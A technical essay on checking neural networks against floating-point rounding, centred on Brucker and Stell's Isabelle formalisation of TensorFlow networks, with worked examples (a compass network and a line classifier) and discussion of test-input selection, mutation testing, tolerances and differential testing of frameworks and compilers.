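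A defender of the verifiers could object that the network in the hardest test never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tried, which combined PyTorch or the Julia library Flux, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten. Szász and colleagues reply that users can rarely list every order of operations that a complex environment might use, so a safe verifier has to allow for all of them. This is reasonable for a network from an untrusted source, but the objection is stronger for a developer who trained the network and controls the computer it runs on. The precision test is harder to dismiss, since all eight tools missed a change that occurs in ordinary use.

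### What verifiers have changed since 2020

Only some verifiers model rounding in the network. Those listed in Murray's survey include ERAN (which contains DeepPoly and DeepZ), FMIPVerify, and tools that translate a network into C code for a program verifier. The survey lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as still assuming real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

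Murray counts ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues found cases that its methods missed. They probably disagree because Murray considers a known number format with standard rounding, while Szász and colleagues also changed the precision and the order of additions.

### Ways to allow for rounding, and what they cost

A verifier can require a margin larger than the computed rounding error. This works with existing runtimes but certifies fewer inputs, and how many fewer depends heavily on the method. Murray compared the new certifier with a version of ERAN's GPU verifier on five image classifiers. With float64 measurements, the new certifier kept at least 98.3% of its real-arithmetic results on four networks and 76.6% on the CIFAR-10 network. The ERAN verifier kept 99.6% on the digit classifier but between 1.3% and 70.0% on the others, even though the comparison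 undercounted the ERAN verifier's float32 rounding. A fixed safety margin chosen by experience takes less computation, but Murray's altered networks show that it can fail when someone else supplies the weights.

Another option is to deploy a network that uses integers or fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied scale. Jia and Rinard recommended such networks, and Szász and colleagues mention them as an alternative. Integer addition is exact and associative unless it overflows, so the order of additions does not matter. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses a typical error model, in which each multiplication with k fractional binary digits adds an error of at most 2^−k. With 16 digits, nine products add at most 0.00014, however large the values are. But someone must prove that no intermediate value overflows. As with quantised weights,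 applying a theorem about the original network to the deployed one also requires a separate error bound.

A verifier can also analyse one exact environment. Szász and colleagues point out that if the runtime always performs operations in the same known order, interval arithmetic that follows this order with the same precision and rounding rule is practically sound. For a runtime with fixed arithmetic, this gives the tightest intervals of the three approaches, but the verifier needs details that library makers often don't publish. Deterministic settings also usually slow the network down. The guarantee applies only to that environment, so a new graphics card, a library update or a different batch size can require repeating the analysis.

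## How does the Isabelle formalisation check itself against TensorFlow?

Brucker and Stell run the trained network in TensorFlow and save its predictions to a text file. They then prove a test lemma in Isabelle, which is a machine-checked statement that the formal network gives nearly the same numbers. The lemma is meant to catch mistakes such as a swapped weight or a wrong activation function, which a bound on rounding error would miss because it covers only the arithmetic.

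In their 2023 paper, Brucker and Stell tried the approach on a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display. Their 2025 Archive of Formal Proofs entry uses two smaller networks as examples. Stell's doctoral thesis, also from 2025, gives a longer account with further examples. In *Congratulations to Amy on passing her PhD viva!*, Brucker calls the thesis an important step towards using neural networks in safety-critical applications.

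### Three definitions of a network

The graph model follows the textbook picture, in which each neuron is a vertex with an identifier, a bias and an activation function, and each connection is an edge with a weight. To compute an output, Isabelle starts at the edge leading to it and works backwards to the inputs. The definition collects a neuron's incoming values in a set. A set keeps only one copy of equal members, so two contributions of 0.5 would count once if the definition didn't pair each value with the identifier of the neuron it came from.

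The list model stores a sequence of layers, as TensorFlow does. A dense layer has a list of biases and, for each neuron, a list of weights. The matrix model has the same layers but uses vectors and matrices. Brucker and Stell recommend the list model for proving properties of a particular network and the matrix model for general theorems.

When an input has the wrong length, the list and matrix models return no result, but the graph model replaces a failed intermediate result with 0 and continues. So if a user gives the nine-input compass network only eight numbers, the graph model returns the outputs for an image whose ninth pixel is off.

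### What the equivalence theorems cover

Brucker and Stell prove that the list and matrix models give the same predictions. Converting the lists in any well-formed list network into vectors and matrices leaves its outputs unchanged for every input of the right length. A second theorem covers the reverse conversion. Both proofs go through the network layer by layer. The main step is to show that multiplying a vector by a matrix gives the same sums as multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products.

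The theorems hold for numbers from any commutative ring, such as the integers or the reals. Float32 numbers don't form a ring, because their addition isn't associative. Two float32 programs, one written with lists and one with matrices, could therefore still differ by rounding errors.

The lemmas about the graph model describe its pattern of connections, for instance that a dense layer links every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. The theorems about equal predictions don't cover this model.

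The examples import the same file once as a list network and once as a matrix network, and repeat the tests for each rather than using the equivalence to avoid repeating them. To carry a test lemma from one import to the other, a user would first have to prove that the imported matrix network equals the conversion of the imported list network.

### What the import command defines and proves

A user imports a network with one line:

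```
import_TensorFlow compass file model/model.json as seq_layer_list
```

The last word selects the model, in this case the list model. The command defines an Isabelle constant for each layer, a table of activation functions and a constant for the whole network. For the list and matrix models, it then proves that the network is well formed:

- The sequence starts with an input layer and ends with an output layer, and neither kind occurs in between.
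- Every activation function returns as many numbers as it receives.
- Every layer expects as many values as the previous layer produces.
- Every dense layer has one bias per neuron and one weight for each pair of input and neuron.

A general theorem then shows that the network returns a result exactly when the input has the right length, which is nine for the compass network. These proofs would expose a missing weight or a misplaced layer, but not a wrong numerical value.

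Isabelle accepts the general lemma `img_length`, but its exact statement is weaker than its name suggests. It requires only that some list y exists for which "if the network's output is y, then y has the right length" is true. Any list of the right length satisfies this, whatever the network computes. The definition of the output layer is what guarantees the output's length, because the layer returns nothing if the length is wrong.

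### Proof modes and what they require users to trust

The import command can produce its proofs in five ways:

| Mode | How Isabelle handles the statement | What a user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| skip | leaves it out | nothing extra, but there is no theorem |
| sorry | accepts it without proof | that the statement is true |
| eval | translates it into a program and runs it | the code generator, its settings and the compiler |
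| nbe (default) | simplifies it with compiled code | the evaluator and the compiler |
| safe | rewrites it in small steps | only Isabelle's core |

In the eval and nbe modes, the core accepts the result of a computation without checking each step, and it marks the resulting theorem. Isabelle's `thm_oracles` command lists these marks, so a reviewer can see which theorems depend on such computations.

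Brucker and Stell note that eval is often much faster than the alternatives, but that its safety depends on how the code generator is set up. For example, one theory in Isabelle's own library makes generated programs use floating-point numbers in place of real numbers, and includes a proof of a false statement as a warning. With that setting, a test lemma that appears to be about real numbers could compare two rounded calculations.

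All the published examples import their networks in eval mode, but a user can prove later lemmas by a different method. The compass test lemmas use compiled evaluation, while the main test lemma for the line classifier uses the simplifier, whose steps Isabelle's core checks. For a small network, a user can therefore prove such lemmas without trusting compiled evaluation, though the proof is slower.

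### The test predicates

The command `import_data_file` reads a text file of numbers, one line per input, and turns it into a list of lists of real numbers. Isabelle then has the test inputs and the recorded TensorFlow outputs as constants, and a user can state how they should relate to the formal network. There are four main predicates:

- Within ε: for each test input, every formal output differs from the recorded one by at most ε.
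- Within an interval: every formal output lies in a given interval. If the interval runs from ε below the recorded output to ε above it, this is the same condition as "within ε".
- Same largest output: the formal and recorded outputs have their largest number in the same position. If two outputs tie, the earlier position counts.
- Minimum margin: for every input the formal network accepts, the largest output exceeds the second largest by at least δ.

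The first three compare the formal network with a file. The minimum-margin predicate uses no file, so it describes only the formal network, but it covers all inputs instead of a list of them.

The documentation also defines the margin for matrices, but this definition handles ties differently from the one for lists. For the outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the list version removes one copy of 0.9 and gives a margin of 0, while the matrix version removes every copy and gives 0.8. The matrix version can therefore give a large margin even when the network's top two classes are tied. The published margin lemmas use the list version, so this doesn't affect them.

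### Missing data can pass unnoticed

The list versions of the first three predicates pair inputs with recorded outputs using Isabelle's `zip` function, which stops at the end of the shorter list. If the input file has 16 inputs but the prediction file has only three lines, the lemma covers only the first three inputs. If the prediction file is empty, the lemma is true for every network.

The same thing can happen within a line, because the "within ε" and interval predicates compare two output lists with `map2`, which also stops at the shorter one. If the formal network outputs (1, 0, 0) and the file contains only the number 1, the comparison succeeds even with a tolerance of 0. A damaged or incomplete prediction file can cause this, but the formal network can't, since its output layer checks the length.

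Some of the published lemmas avoid part of the problem by naming lines individually, as in "the output for input 3 is close to prediction 3". If that line were missing, Isabelle would be comparing an unspecified value, and the proof would normally fail. For lemmas about a whole file, a user can add two short statements that the files have the same number of lines and that every recorded line has the expected number of outputs. Isabelle can prove both by counting.

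### The compass network

The compass network reads a display of three by three pixels and decides which of four directions it shows. Both of its dense layers use the identity as activation function, so a reader can recompute its outputs with a calculator. The table gives the four patterns row by row, with 1 for a lit pixel, and the outputs that follow from the imported weights:

| Direction | Pattern | Outputs | Margin |
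|---|---|---|---|
| north-west | 111 110 101 | 1.097, −1.374, −1.692, −0.879 | 1.976 |
| north-east | 111 011 101 | 1.133, 5.885, 1.682, −8.219 | 4.204 |
| south-east | 101 011 111 | 0.843, −1.489, 3.479, −2.215 | 2.636 |
| south-west | 101 110 111 | 0.806, −8.749, 0.105, 5.125 | 4.318 |

The largest output is in the first position for north-west, the second for north-east, and so on. Brucker and Stell prove these four classifications for both the list and the matrix model. These lemmas show that the formal network gives the right answers, but they contain no TensorFlow output. The comparison with TensorFlow is in separate lemmas:

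| Model | Recorded data | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| graph | four inputs | 0.0001 |
| list | four inputs | 0.001 |
| list | the whole file | 0.000001 |
| matrix | four inputs | 0.001 |
| matrix | the whole file | 0.000001 |

Brucker and Stell attribute the tolerance to the difference between real numbers and 32-bit arithmetic, but they don't derive it from an error bound. For inputs between −1 and 1, rounding and decimal weights together can change an output of this network by at most about 0.000022. A failed check with a tolerance of 0.001 would therefore point to a mistake, such as a wrong weight, while one with a tolerance of 0.000001 might only mean that rounding errors were larger than usual.

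The stricter tolerance makes small mistakes much easier to detect. The largest weight in the second layer is about 2.4 in absolute value. If one first-layer weight were wrong by 0.0004, no output on these displays would change by more than 0.00096, so the test at 0.001 could still succeed, but the test at 0.000001 would almost certainly fail. The formal network passes the stricter test, which is good evidence that the importer read these weights correctly, to the extent that the test inputs use them separately.

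The four direction patterns can't detect every error in importing the weights. The four corner pixels and the centre pixel are lit in every pattern, so if an importer swapped the weights of the top-left and top-right pixels, every sum in the first layer would stay the same for all four patterns. A comparison on these patterns would succeed even with a tolerance of 0. Detecting the swap would require another input, such as a display with only the top-left pixel lit, for which the swap would change the second output by 2.37.

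### A hand-written copy of the graph

For the graph model, the documentation also contains a hand-written version of the compass network, with a separate definition for each neuron and edge. Brucker and Stell prove that this network is equal to the imported one by showing that the lists of neurons and edges are identical and that the activation tables agree. The two networks therefore give exactly the same outputs for every input, with no tolerance.

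The proof is good at detecting changes in the importer. It was the check that failed in November 2025, when a software update altered the digits of the weights. But the hand-written fractions have exactly the digits that the importer produces, so they probably come from its output. If the importer had swapped two weights from the start, a copy made from that output would contain the same swap and the proof would still succeed. To check the decoding independently, someone would have to write the copy from the binary file or the weights in Keras.

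The documentation also has hand-written list and matrix versions, but their weights belong to a different network. For instance, their first bias is about 0.092, while the imported one is about 0.007. Isabelle proves that these versions are well formed but does not compare them with the imported networks.

### The line classifier

The line classifier labels a greyscale image of two by two pixels as containing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Each pixel is a number from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The hidden layer uses the binary step, which returns 0 for v ≤ 0 and 1 for v > 0.

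Isabelle can simplify the whole network to a short formula. Write the input as [x3, x2, x1, x0] and let

y = 2(x3 + 2x2 + 4x1 + 8x0)

The output depends only on where y lies among eight thresholds:

| Range of y | Output |
|---|---|
| up to 5 | [1, 0, 0] |
| above 5, up to 7 | [0, 1, 0] |
| above 7, up to 9 | [1, 0, 0] |
| above 9, up to 11 | [0, 0, 1] |
| above 11, up to 19 | [1, 0, 0] |
| above 19, up to 21 | [0, 0, 1] |
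| above 21, up to 23 | [1, 0, 0] |
| above 23, up to 25 | [0, 1, 0] |
| above 25 | [1, 0, 0] |

The output [1, 0, 0] means "no line". If the four numbers describe the image row by row, [0, 1, 0] means a horizontal line and [0, 0, 1] a vertical one. For a purely black and white image, y/2 is the whole number from 0 to 15 whose binary digits are the pixels. A black row gives y = 6 or y = 24, and a black column gives y = 10 or y = 20. Since y is even for all 16 such images and the thresholds are all odd, y is always at least 1 away from the nearest threshold.

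The formula is much easier to review than the network's layers. It also shows that even a single grey pixel, [0, 0, 0.75, 0], gives y = 6 and therefore counts as a horizontal line. Brucker and Stell describe a similar case, in which a pixel with a value of only 0.05 makes the network report a horizontal line where a person would see none.

### Which lemma compares it with TensorFlow?

Brucker and Stell prove three lemmas about the line classifier and conclude that its formal definition "computes the same prediction as the TensorFlow trained network". The lemmas are:

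| Lemma | What it compares | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| `grid_meets_predictions` | formal outputs and recorded TensorFlow outputs, within 0.000001 | the lines of the test file |
| `grid_meets_expectations_max_classifier` | formal class and correct class | the lines of a smaller test file |
| `grid_min_delta_classifier` | largest and second-largest formal output, at least 1 apart | every list of four real numbers |

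Only `grid_meets_predictions` uses TensorFlow's outputs. The lemma about correct classes shows that the formal network classifies some examples correctly. If the TensorFlow model also classifies them correctly, the two agree on those examples, but the lemma doesn't show that it does.

The margin lemma usefully rules out ambiguous outputs from the formal network, but it is no evidence that the network matches the trained model. Many different networks satisfy it. The formal network always returns one 1 and two 0s, so its margin is always exactly 1. The lemma would also hold for a network that returned [1, 0, 0] for every image, or for the line classifier if an importer swapped its horizontal and vertical outputs.

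The comparison with recorded outputs does provide such evidence, because it tests the whole route from the trained network through the saved file to the formal definition. It can reveal mistakes that the well-formedness proofs can't. For example, the manual includes a Python script that trains a NOR network with a hard sigmoid. If a user ran a similar script in Keras 3, the comparison could expose the mismatch between the two hard-sigmoid formulas.

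The tolerance of 0.000001 matters less for the line classifier than for the compass network. The classifier's formal outputs are exactly 0 or 1. If the runtime also returns only 0 or 1, two outputs are either equal or differ by 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 would be just as strict.

Even the comparison with recorded outputs covers only the inputs in the file, while the quoted sentence has no such restriction. The lemma also doesn't establish where the recorded numbers came from, so a reviewer has to trust that someone produced them with the right network. Repeating the test would require a record of the TensorFlow version and hardware. Elsewhere Brucker and Stell write more cautiously that the comparison provides "confidence that our formalisation is accurate", which fits the lemmas better.

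A more exact conclusion is that the formal network's outputs are within 0.000001 of the recorded outputs on the inputs in this file. How far this generalises to other inputs depends on the choice of test inputs and on how the network behaves between them.

### An input near a threshold

For a network with a step function, outputs can change abruptly between test inputs. Take the image [0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0]. With these exact decimals,

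y = 2(0.1 + 0.4 + 2 + 0) = 5

This is on the threshold, and the output is [1, 0, 0]. But float32 can't represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, and the nearest float32 numbers are slightly larger, about 0.1000000015 and 0.2000000030. If the rest of the calculation is exact, they give y = 5 + 2^−26, which is about 0.000000015 above the threshold, and the output is then [0, 1, 0].

A float32 calculation on the same inputs rounds again. Following the formula from the inside out:

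1. 4x1 + 8x0 is exactly 2.
2. Adding 2x2 gives about 2.400000006, which float32 rounds to about 2.400000095.
3. Adding x3 gives about 2.500000097, which float32 rounds to 2.5.
4. Doubling gives y = 5.

The output is [1, 0, 0] again. The three calculations compare as follows:

| Inputs | Arithmetic | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact decimals | exact | 5 | [1, 0, 0] |
| float32 numbers | exact | 5 + 2^−26 | [0, 1, 0] |
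| float32 numbers | float32 | 5 | [1, 0, 0] |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison, because the formal network and the float32 calculation receive the same float32 input. They choose different classes, and two of the three outputs differ by 1. The first and last rows agree only because one rounding error happens to cancel another.

A test lemma with this image could therefore succeed or fail depending on how the tester writes the input file. If the tester types 0.1 and 0.2, Isabelle uses those exact decimals and the formal network returns [1, 0, 0]. If NumPy's `savetxt` writes the file from a float32 array, it prints 19 significant digits by default. Isabelle keeps them all, so the formal network receives almost exactly the float32 values and returns [0, 1, 0].

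This example evaluates the simplified formula, and TensorFlow evaluates the layers, so it doesn't show what TensorFlow would return. Isabelle derived the formula using exact algebra, which doesn't preserve rounding errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden neuron has the weights 2, 4, 8 and 16 for x3, x2, x1 and x0, and a bias of −5. A float32 routine that starts with the bias and then adds the products could get either answer:

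| Order of pixels | Running sum (rounded) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x2, x1, x0 | −5, −4.8, −4, 0, 0 | 0 |
| x0, x1, x2, x3 | −5, −5, −1, −0.2, 0.000000015 | 1 |

The step function turns a difference of 0.000000015 into a difference of 1. A routine's order of additions can thus decide the class.

Isabelle's binary step returns 0 for an input of exactly 0, but a programmer could equally define a step function that returns 1 there. Brucker and Stell's table matching their activation functions to TensorFlow's has no row for the binary step. Black and white test images wouldn't reveal a difference between the two conventions, because none of them puts y on a threshold.

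### No small tolerance covers every input

If the formula is calculated in float32, no tolerance below 1 can hold on a domain that contains the image [0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0]. Better rounding would confine the problem to sums closer to the thresholds, but it wouldn't generally remove it. Whenever a rounding error moves a sum across a threshold, the output of a binary step changes by 1, however small the error. Unless later weights happen to cancel that change, no small tolerance can hold over the whole domain of a network with step activations.

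The margin lemma doesn't help near the line classifier's thresholds. The classifier's outputs jump there, so its margin stays at 1. The lemma therefore requires corresponding outputs to differ by less than 0.5, but they can differ by 1.

The same problem affects some of the robustness lemmas that Brucker and Stell prove for the line classifier. One of them covers images with a dark first column, in which x3 and x1 are between 0.95 and 1 and x2 and x0 are between 0 and 0.05. The formal network returns [0, 0, 1] for all of them. The largest possible y in this region is

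2(1 + 0.1 + 4 + 0.4) = 11

This is exactly on a threshold, so even a tiny increase in y at that corner would cross it. The float32 number nearest to 0.05 is slightly larger than 0.05 and therefore outside the region. For the image [1, 0.05, 1, 0.05] stored in float32, the formal network computes a y just above 11 and returns [1, 0, 0], or "no line". The theorem is true, but it doesn't cover the image a user probably has in mind when typing 0.05.

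By contrast, one of the lemmas about horizontal lines leaves a margin between y and the thresholds at 5 and 7. It allows the dark pixels x3 and x2 to be between 0.96 and 1 and the light pixels to be between 0 and 0.04. This puts y between 5.76 and 6.96, at least 0.04 from either threshold.

That suggests a better condition for comparing a step network with its runtime. With pixels between 0 and 1, float32 rounding can change y in the formula by at most about 0.0000054, whatever the order of additions. The exact and float32 versions of the formula therefore give identical outputs whenever y is more than that distance from all eight thresholds. This condition excludes only thin strips of the domain around the thresholds. Proving the same for TensorFlow would require repeating the calculation with the hidden layer's stored weights and biases, and adding a bound for the rounding in the output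 layer.

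## Which test inputs would expose a mismatch?

A short list of test inputs is conclusive for a network whose activation functions are all the identity. Such a network is an affine map, so each output is a weighted sum of the n inputs plus a constant, which gives n + 1 unknown numbers per output. In exact arithmetic, n + 1 test inputs determine them all, provided the test inputs are affinely independent (none is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1).

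### Ten inputs for the compass network

The compass network has nine inputs and only identity activations, so ten test inputs are enough to determine its function. The blank display and the nine displays with a single lit pixel are a convenient choice. The blank display gives the constants, and each single-pixel display then gives the weights for that pixel. These tests don't determine the stored numbers. For example, doubling every number in the first layer and halving the second layer's weights leaves all outputs the same.

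In the test lemmas where Brucker and Stell name individual inputs, they test only four, but ten are needed. If these are the four direction patterns, only three of them are independent tests. Adding the north-west and south-east patterns pixel by pixel gives the same result as adding the north-east and south-west patterns. The outputs of any affine network add up in the same way, so if two such networks agree exactly on three of the patterns, they also agree on the fourth.

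Recorded outputs contain rounding errors, so a real test shows agreement within some ε instead of equality. Let d(x) be the difference between two affine networks in one output, and let e_i be the display with only pixel i lit. For a black-and-white image with k ≥ 1 lit pixels,

d(x) = d(0) + Σ (d(e_i) − d(0)) = Σ d(e_i) − (k − 1) d(0)

where the sums run over the lit pixels. If the networks agree within ε on the ten test displays, then |d(x)| ≤ kε + (k − 1)ε = (2k − 1)ε, which is at most 17ε for nine pixels. The bound covers grey images too, because an affine function of pixels between 0 and 1 reaches its largest absolute value where every pixel is 0 or 1.

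Because of rounding, TensorFlow's float32 outputs are not exactly affine. If rounding changes each output by at most ρ, the bound becomes 17ε + 18ρ, which is 0.00036 for ε = 0.000001 and the compass network's rounding bound of ρ = 0.000019. By the margin rule, ten successful tests would then guarantee that both networks assign the same class to every image with a margin above 0.00072. The argument assumes that both networks are affine apart from rounding, so a tester also has to check the activation functions.

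### A wrong weight that every test misses

A ReLU network is affine only within a region where each ReLU stays on or stays off, and all but the smallest networks have too many such regions to test one by one. Tests in one region reveal nothing about the outgoing weights of a neuron that is off there. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

and suppose an importer reads the 3 as 30:

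| Input | Correct output | Output with the wrong weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 16 |

The first three inputs would determine an affine map, but they don't reveal a tenfold error here because the ReLU outputs 0 on all of them.

Step functions cause similar problems. In the line classifier, y is even for all 16 black-and-white images, and the lowest threshold is 5. If an importer changed that threshold to 5.9, all 16 outputs would still be correct. But the image [0.96, 0.96, 0, 0] gives y = 5.76, so the imported network would output "no line", although Brucker and Stell proved that the correct output is a horizontal line.

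### Testing one layer at a time

Each dense layer is affine before its activation function, so the argument for the compass network also works for a single layer of a ReLU or step network. The tester feeds the zero vector and each unit vector to the layer in both models and compares the weighted sums. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs needs 785 + 101 = 886 tests, however many regions it has. Feeding (0, 1) to the last layer of the small ReLU network gives 3 in one model and 30 in the other, which exposes the wrong weight. In the line classifier, if a hidden neuron computes y − 5 before its step, the blank image gives −5 in the correct network and −5.9 in the damaged one.

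The activation functions need their own tests, with inputs on both sides of every bend or jump. For instance, an input of 1 distinguishes the two hard sigmoids.

Comparing intermediate values also helps in deep networks, where later layers can mask an early error. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into the GPU routines of 48 networks and ran the random tests from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The tests missed between 44% and 49% of the faults in the first half of each network, and 39% in the last quarter. The differences between networks were much larger. The tests missed 90% of the faults in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but 11% in ResNet-18, which has normalisation layers and branches. Some of these faults may be undetectable by any input.

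A layer-by-layer comparison also locates the fault. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared networks on different processors from the earliest operator forward until the outputs diverged.

Testing each layer separately can't replace a test of the whole network, though. A compiler may fuse several layers in the deployed version, and extracting one layer's output can prevent the fusion. A fault in the fused routine would then go unnoticed.

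### Inputs that reveal particular mistakes

To expose a missing ReLU, a test must produce a negative value where the ReLU should be. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so a ReLU applied directly to them never changes them. Du and colleagues point out that more random inputs from the same range can't reveal that the ReLU was removed.

The best inputs for exposing a wrong threshold lie just on either side of the correct one. In the line classifier, [0, 0, 0.62, 0] gives y = 4.96 and [0, 0, 0.63, 0] gives y = 5.04. The correct network classifies the first as no line and the second as a horizontal line. Testing both images detects any shift of this threshold by more than 0.04. Inputs near the boundary between two classes are useful for the same reason, as long as their margin is larger than any rounding error.

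Detecting transposed axes requires an asymmetric input, but asymmetry alone may not be enough. Transposing the image [0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4] changes y from 9.8 to 9.4, but the line classifier outputs "vertical line" both times. An image with one black row is a better test because transposing it turns a horizontal line into a vertical one. Where the network allows it, the image should also have different numbers of rows and columns, so that a swapped shape causes an error.

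Mostly blank inputs can miss indexing mistakes, because a wrong index often reads another zero. Du and colleagues found 90 faults that they could detect only with dense random inputs. Testing a dense layer with every unit vector avoids this problem, but testing with only a few may not. Array size also matters because GPU routines process data in blocks, and a fault in the code for an incomplete last block appears only when the size isn't a multiple of the block size.

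Extreme values can trigger faults in how an operator handles special cases. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, gave TensorFlow's inverse error function the largest float32 number below 1. The function returned infinity instead of 3.83, a fault TensorFlow's developers have since fixed. A formal model on real numbers has no infinity or NaN, so comparisons with it should use very large or very small finite values.

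Very large inputs can also make correct programs disagree. Du and colleagues found that scaling the inputs by 300 in a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs made a correct routine exceed KernelBench's tolerance. Inputs that all had the same sign could be far larger, because the result and the tolerance grew with them. A random tester that they rebuilt from a published description rejected correct routines 107 times because the inputs were too large.

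### Damaging the import on purpose

A tester can measure a set of inputs by fault injection, also called mutation testing:

1. Make many copies of the formal model, each with one deliberate mistake, such as two swapped weights, a missing bias or a wrong activation function.
2. Run the test inputs on every copy and count how many fail.
3. Examine the copies that pass. Either the mistake doesn't change the function, or the test set needs another input.

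The compass network is small enough to check partly by hand. It has nine pixels, so there are 36 ways to swap the weights of two pixels. The four direction patterns miss the 10 swaps among the corner and centre pixels because those pixels are lit in every pattern. Each of the other 26 swaps has the same effect as changing at least one pattern. Testing each pixel separately would reveal any swap between two pixels whose weights have different effects.

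Du and colleagues did this on a large scale, with 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could reveal. KernelBench's five random inputs missed 16.9% of them:

| Type of fault | Examples | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus instead of minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | swapped axes | 14.4% |
| Boundary | skipped last elements | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | missing wait between threads | 27.8% |
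| Precision | 16-bit instead of 32-bit sums | 78.6% |

Two chosen inputs per problem, usually one dense random input and one aimed at a weak spot, detected 98.0% of the faults. In a check for overfitting to these faults, inputs chosen using half of them still detected 94.8% of the other half.

The score depends on which faults the tester injects. If the tester injected only arithmetic mistakes, the five random inputs would score highly. Du and colleagues therefore use their scores to compare test sets, not to certify that a routine is correct.

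### How wide should the tolerance be?

Most tools accept an output r as a match for a reference value f if

|r − f| ≤ a + b|f|

where a is the absolute tolerance and b the relative one. A purely absolute tolerance can be far too wide for small outputs. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a routine that returns only zeros passes.

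A purely relative tolerance is too strict when large terms nearly cancel. If the NOR network's bias were 9.3426, the exact sum for (1, 1) would be about 0.000017. Rounding the sum of the two weights would cause an error of about 0.0000005, which is 3% of the result. Combining relative and absolute tolerances avoids both extremes, but their values still need to suit the network.

Typical values vary widely. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), which compares compiled and uncompiled networks, uses 0.001 for both. The other entries below are defaults or choices from tools and studies already mentioned:

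| Tool or study | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy's allclose | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 |
| PyTorch's assert_close, float32 | 0.00001 | 0.0000013 |
| PyTorch's assert_close, bfloat16 | 0.00001 | 0.016 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Duan and colleagues | 0.001 | none |
| KernelBench | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Isabelle's compass lemmas | 0.000001 to 0.001 | none |

The compass documentation also evaluates some comparisons at 0.15, without stating them as lemmas. At that tolerance, a test of a single neuron's output couldn't distinguish the two hard sigmoids, which differ by at most 0.083.

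*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) reports similar problems in libraries of GPU routines. A test in vLLM, a program for running language models, set both tolerances to 0.5 and missed a wrong memory offset. In the histories of 11 libraries, developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. But PyTorch's tight defaults rejected 24% of one library's correct runs, often because the 16-bit reference was less accurate than the routine it was used to check. A formal model over the real numbers avoids this inaccuracy in the reference because its arithmetic is exact.

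A better method is to derive the tolerance from the rounding bound for a test input, which ensures that a correct import is never rejected. For the compass network, rounding and decimal weights together give a tolerance of 0.000022. Fault injection then shows whether the mistakes of interest cause larger differences.

If they don't, the tester can run the trained model in float64. For the compass network, rounding is then negligible, and decimal weights can cause a difference of at most 0.0000028. Any larger difference comes from a mistake in the import or in an operator.

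Several hardware and training teams also derive tolerances from the number of additions. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) does this and compares each operator's output with a more precise CPU calculation. *DTX* (2026), which describes a training chip that adds numbers in pairs, lets the tolerance grow with the logarithm of the number of terms. It allows a tolerance only where the order of additions can vary and requires bit-identical results elsewhere.

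Worst-case bounds can be too wide for long sums. If rounding errors average out to zero, the likely error grows with √n instead of n. For 1,000 terms and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula Shi uses gives a bound of about 207u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, compared with 1,000u in the worst case. Rounding errors don't average out for structured inputs, such as an array of identical numbers, where the same error repeats.

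Shi's tool calculates a separate tolerance for each output element. On one GPU, it detected 116 of 124 injected faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and it raised no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs. A fixed tolerance can do equally well if someone chooses it after seeing the faults and test inputs. For one library, such a tolerance detected 52 of 53 faults, compared with 50 for Shi's tool, but it rejected at least half of the correct runs on a new kind of input.

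### What comparisons between frameworks and compilers have found

Differential testing means running the same calculation in two or more programs and investigating any disagreement. Duan and colleagues compared operators in seven libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and JAX. They found 72 reproducible discrepancies, of which developers have confirmed 25 and fixed 23. Developers have not yet replied about most of the rest.

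They would have missed 22 of the 72 without boundary values, infinities and NaNs among the inputs. Raising the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.01 missed 8 of the 68 output differences, while lowering it to 0.0001 found no more. They also replayed 50 of the cases on a CPU and a GPU, and the results matched every time. Agreement between two processors is weak evidence that an operator is correct, because both can run the same mistaken definition.

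Comparing processors does reveal other faults. Wen and colleagues generated 100,000 networks from parts of real ones and compared five types of processor. Of the 87,840 networks that ran on all five, 0.2% gave different outputs on AMD hardware than on NVIDIA, as did 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on Apple. One fault on the Mac was in the padding operator, which overwrote existing data when the padding exceeded a certain size (65,536 in one case), so tests with small arrays would never trigger it.

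Compilers can also cause wrong outputs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that changed a network's output without an error message. Common triggers were extreme values, unusual parameter settings, and operations that modify an array while another variable refers to the same memory. Five existing testing tools together found only 26 of the 77 bugs usable for comparison. The tools often ran the right operator but with inputs that didn't trigger the bug. For instance, a negative axis number made the compiler rearrange one operator's output incorrectly.

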